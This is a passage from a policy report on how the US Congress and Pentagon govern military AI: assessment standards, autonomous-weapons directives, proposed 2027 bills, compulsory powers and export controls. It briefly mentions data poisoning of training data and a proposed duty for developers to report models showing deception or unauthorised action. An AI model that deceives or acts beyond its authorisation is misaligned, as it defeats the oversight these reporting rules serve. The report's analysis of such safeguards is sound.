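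Section 1533 creates a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The team must write guidelines for choosing future models and a standard method for assessing the models the department uses, covering their performance, security, testing and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum scores. Any scores written into law would soon be out of date, but without them the Pentagon can decide what is good enough.

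The timetable is slow for AI. The assessment method is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, so the department could adopt and discard several generations of models before January 2028. A system must have at least 500 users a year to count as "major". GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a tool that 50 officers use to choose targets would not, even though its mistakes could be much worse.

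Section 1513 requires security rules for companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon. The rules must cover insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from. The Pentagon must weigh these protections against how much they would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, given Hegseth's strategy, and want Congress to check that the Pentagon takes the risks seriously.

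### Directive 3000.09 and reports to Congress

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in January 2023. Trump has since ordered another rewrite. The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand. For example, a commander might study an area and decide to launch a weapon that then finds and attacks targets by itself.

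A Pentagon directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A slightly different group of three has to approve it again before forces use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is policy, not law, a defence secretary can loosen it without a vote in Congress.

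Congress has responded by requiring more information. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, including the reasons for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can attach a classified annex.

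The report can give lawmakers a reason to hold a hearing or cut off money, though it arrives after the decision and can't itself stop a weapon. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. An "urgent" exception could therefore continue for years with little attention.

The 2026 act also created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must propose how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and control advanced AI, including AGI. It must also forecast what adversaries will do with the technology. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year.

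The committee may not achieve much. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required a meeting only every three months, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. The Pentagon was supposed to set it up by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by the end of June 2026. The Pentagon had no duty to announce the committee, so it may still have met the deadline. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee, and whether busy officials take it seriously may depend on that kind of pressure from Congress.

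### The proposals for 2027

Congress could write parts of the directive into law, so that a defence secretary couldn't change them alone. Three texts from June 2026 differ mainly in how much they leave to the Pentagon.

The House Armed Services Committee's bill would leave the Pentagon the most discretion. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems within a year, including procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The bill also calls for a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

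The Senate committee would write the weapons review into law and explain what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. Its independent testing office would check that weapons work against an enemy that adapts, although Liang notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

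The Senate committee's text would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It includes less on domestic surveillance than several Democratic senators wanted, and leaves unclear whether the Pentagon could still waive the weapons review. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and deploy AI agents across the department.

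Much of this text came from Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. Some of it draws on Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon after disagreements over the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. That may explain why lawmakers who favour more military AI also wanted more control over it.

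The strictest text is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons. It would also ban autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming weapons. To field any other autonomous weapon, the defence secretary would need Congress to pass a resolution naming the system, and the permission would expire after three years.

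S. 4656 would also require the Pentagon to add a reporting duty to its new and existing contracts with suppliers of frontier models. A developer would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to obtain its secrets, or tampering with its training data or supply chain. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception or unauthorised action. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

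These duties would loosen the ties by limiting what the military may do with AI, but tighten them by giving it a much closer view of what goes on inside AI companies. A developer would have to report misbehavior it found in its own tests as well as misbehavior during military use. These reports would help the Pentagon avoid a dangerous model, but officials could also use them to follow a developer's most advanced capabilities.

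In October Gillibrand and Banks proposed a bill that keeps the reporting and leaves out the limits on use. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would also have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, and certify every 90 days that their information is still correct. Banks presented the bill as a defence against spies, which may win more Republican votes than a limit on weapons would.

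### What had become law by December 2026

None of the 2027 proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. A motion to move towards debating the Senate committee's bill won 50 votes to 46 in the Senate in July, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The full House passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's text when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two in October.

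*HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, which runs to 4,110 pages, on 8 December. The House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including temporary funding for the government. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

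Until then, the fiscal 2026 act is the main recent statute on how the Pentagon manages AI. It mostly requires committees, standards and notices. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put firmer limits into the 2027 act. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that even the Senate's proposals left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

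### One contract under three sets of rules

Suppose an American command at war buys a frontier model to sort intelligence reports by subject and urgency. The developer runs the model in a secure cloud. Months later, the staff want the model to rank people named in the reports as possible targets for air strikes. A person would still approve every strike, and the command's lawyers consider the use legal, but the developer objects.

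The contract might allow any lawful use, or it might include the developer's ban on recommending people as targets. In a third version, it allows any lawful use, but Congress has passed S. 4656.

| | Any-lawful-use term | Developer's restriction | Limits set by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the use | The commander and the commander's superiors | The developer too, by blocking requests or suspending the service | A senior Pentagon official, by refusing to approve it |
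| Who learns of it | Military staff, and perhaps the developer's cleared engineers | The developer, if it can monitor a classified system | The armed services committees, normally 15 days before the first use of this kind |
| If the developer withdraws | The military loses the model when the contract lets the developer leave | The military may lose it suddenly, during the dispute | The military loses the model but should have a fallback ready |

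Under the any-lawful-use term, the developer can complain or decline to renew, but it can't call the ranking a breach of contract. A court could in theory stop an unlawful use, but the people on the list are abroad and don't know about it.

The developer's restriction formally gives it more power, but the developer must first notice the prohibited use. A classifier may have trouble distinguishing between ranking reports by urgency and ranking the people in them. The restriction's wording also matters, since Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons wouldn't have covered this case.

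S. 4656 would allow the ranking, but because it treats AI that supports lethal targeting as a "high-consequence" use, it would require written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. That official would have to confirm that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality, arranged to keep records and prepared for a failure. The original sorting might also need approval if it was already informing decisions about strikes.

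The bill would still have weaknesses. Congress would get notice of each category of use, not of each new system, and in an emergency the notice could come 48 hours after deployment. Neither the developer nor the public would have a right to sue under the bill, so if an official approved a badly tested system, lawmakers would have to find out and act.

If the staff made a second request, for the same model to build files on Americans inside the United States, S. 4656 would generally forbid it, with exceptions such as a specific and credible threat to a military base. The any-lawful-use term would then no longer cover those files, because it covers only lawful uses. The statute would restrict how the military uses the model without anyone having to renegotiate the contract or any executive having to defy the Pentagon.

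In all three versions, the developer's withdrawal does less damage if the military has its own copy of the model. If the only copy is run by the developer, the government may want a way to make the developer stay.

### Compulsory powers

The US government's strongest tool for tightening these ties is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. The government can use it to make companies accept defence orders and fill them first, to pay companies to expand production, and to collect information about industry.

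In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients. In 2023 President Biden used the act's information-gathering power to require companies training the largest AI models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act therefore lets presidents tie companies more closely to the state, but a new president can quickly change how it is used.

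The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering ventilators than to resolving a dispute over restrictions on how an AI model is used. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can generally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. A developer could argue that its usage policy is a usual term and that it has never sold a model without safeguards. The government could reply that it wants the same model on different terms, or it could change the rules. Either way, the government would still have trouble forcing unwilling engineers to do good work.

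The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a milder form of pressure in a bill that would make contractors submit plans to invest in more production or face limits on what they pay shareholders. This could work on a defence contractor with few other customers, but a commercial developer that objected could give up its Pentagon contracts instead.

### Exchange of staff

People who move between companies and armed forces can carry knowledge that no contract describes. In June 2025, four technology executives became Army reserve officers: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They joined a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time while keeping their civilian careers. The Army's Training With Industry programme also places officers in companies for up to a year.

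Either a government or a company can offer staff exchanges, which nearly always bring the two closer. An engineer who has watched a military headquarters at work will understand why its staff need software that runs without an internet connection, and an officer who has worked at an AI developer may be harder to mislead with a sales demonstration.

Conflicts of interest are the main problem. An executive who helps the Army decide what it needs may work for a company that sells those products. The Army can keep the executive out of decisions about particular contracts, but the executive will still know what he has heard about its plans. Competitors without an officer in the unit have reason to complain. The benefits are also limited, because four part-time advisers can't do much about slow approvals or bad data.

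Company staff can get closer to military operations without joining the armed forces. The Senate committee's bill would let US Cyber Command hire companies for a trial in which they would use their own equipment to gain and keep access to computer networks. Government employees or service members would oversee them. A company doing this work would take a more direct part in a conflict than one that only sells a model, and an enemy might reasonably treat its staff and computers as targets.

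### Export controls, investment rules and the Chinese military companies list

Trade rules mostly affect ties between one country's companies and another country's military. The US Commerce Department decides which chips and software need an export licence, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. Governments can also loosen these rules. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

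Controls on chips also give China a reason to depend less on American suppliers. When officials push Chinese developers towards Huawei, the developers get worse chips for now but form closer ties with the state. The controls may therefore bring Chinese companies closer to the PLA, even as they separate American companies from it.

The fiscal 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies operating in the United States, including those that have ties to the PLA or contribute to military–civil fusion. The list now includes Alibaba and Baidu. A listing doesn't stop Americans from using a company's products or buying its shares. However, the Pentagon hasn't been allowed to sign contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from June 2027 it will also have to avoid buying their products through other suppliers. Banks and customers may also avoid listed companies.

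The evidence for listing a company can be weak. The Pentagon designated the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company under an earlier law, citing its investment in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received for contributing to Chinese socialism. A federal judge blocked the designation in 2021, and the Pentagon then agreed to remove it. If building civilian AI is enough to get a company designated as military, a Chinese developer gains little by refusing to work for the PLA.

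Congress also uses the annual defence act for this purpose. The 2019 act effectively stopped the government from using Huawei's and ZTE's equipment, and the 2026 act did the same for some foreign AI, including DeepSeek's. The 2026 act also wrote into law limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technology. Fox News reports that a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI didn't make it into that act.

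The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes a ban on some defence research funding for researchers who receive support from foreign institutions that the Pentagon has listed as security concerns. The final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, published by the House, would extend the ban. The ban may stop some technology from reaching the PLA, while also cutting off scientific contacts that have nothing to do with weapons.

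China has similar tools. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American company that sells drones to the US Army, over sales to Taiwan. Skydio relied on China for its batteries and had to ration them. The company kept its military customers, but other dual-use companies learned that they could lose a Chinese supplier if they took a defence contract.

### International commitments

Governments can also promise each other to keep AI out of certain military decisions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and neither leader could bind a successor. A national law can make such a promise harder to abandon. If the Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions became law, a later American president couldn't drop it without Congress.

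Congress has used defence legislation to support cooperation with a rival before. The Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, started as a proposed amendment to the annual defence act, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Compliance with an agreement about software would be much harder to check than the destruction of missiles, which can be counted.

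Commitments between allies usually tighten the ties. The Senate committee's bill would start a joint programme with Israel covering defence research, testing and industrial cooperation. A company that joined could gain Israel's military as a second customer, but a use restriction it had negotiated with the Pentagon might not apply to Israel unless it negotiated one there too.

### What is hard to undo

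A contract is relatively easy to end, although the Pentagon needed seven or eight months to replace Claude. Laws can include an end date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to review how they have worked. A government can easily lift export controls, but the Chinese chip factories built in response will remain.

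Handing over model weights is much harder to reverse. A developer can ask a military to delete its copy, but it can't search a classified network to check that it did. A developer that publishes its weights can't take them back from any army. How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. That may take a year or two if the model is used to write software, but much longer if it is used to sort reports.

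Systems built around one supplier, such as Palantir's, cause a slower kind of lock-in. A defence ministry can limit it by requiring standard interfaces, keeping its own data in a usable form and regularly trying a second supplier. These precautions cost money every year, and they are easy to cut while the first supplier is doing a good job.

The more cautious choice would be hosted access with a clear exit clause rather than a permanent copy of the model's weights, although commanders would still worry about losing access to the model in a war.
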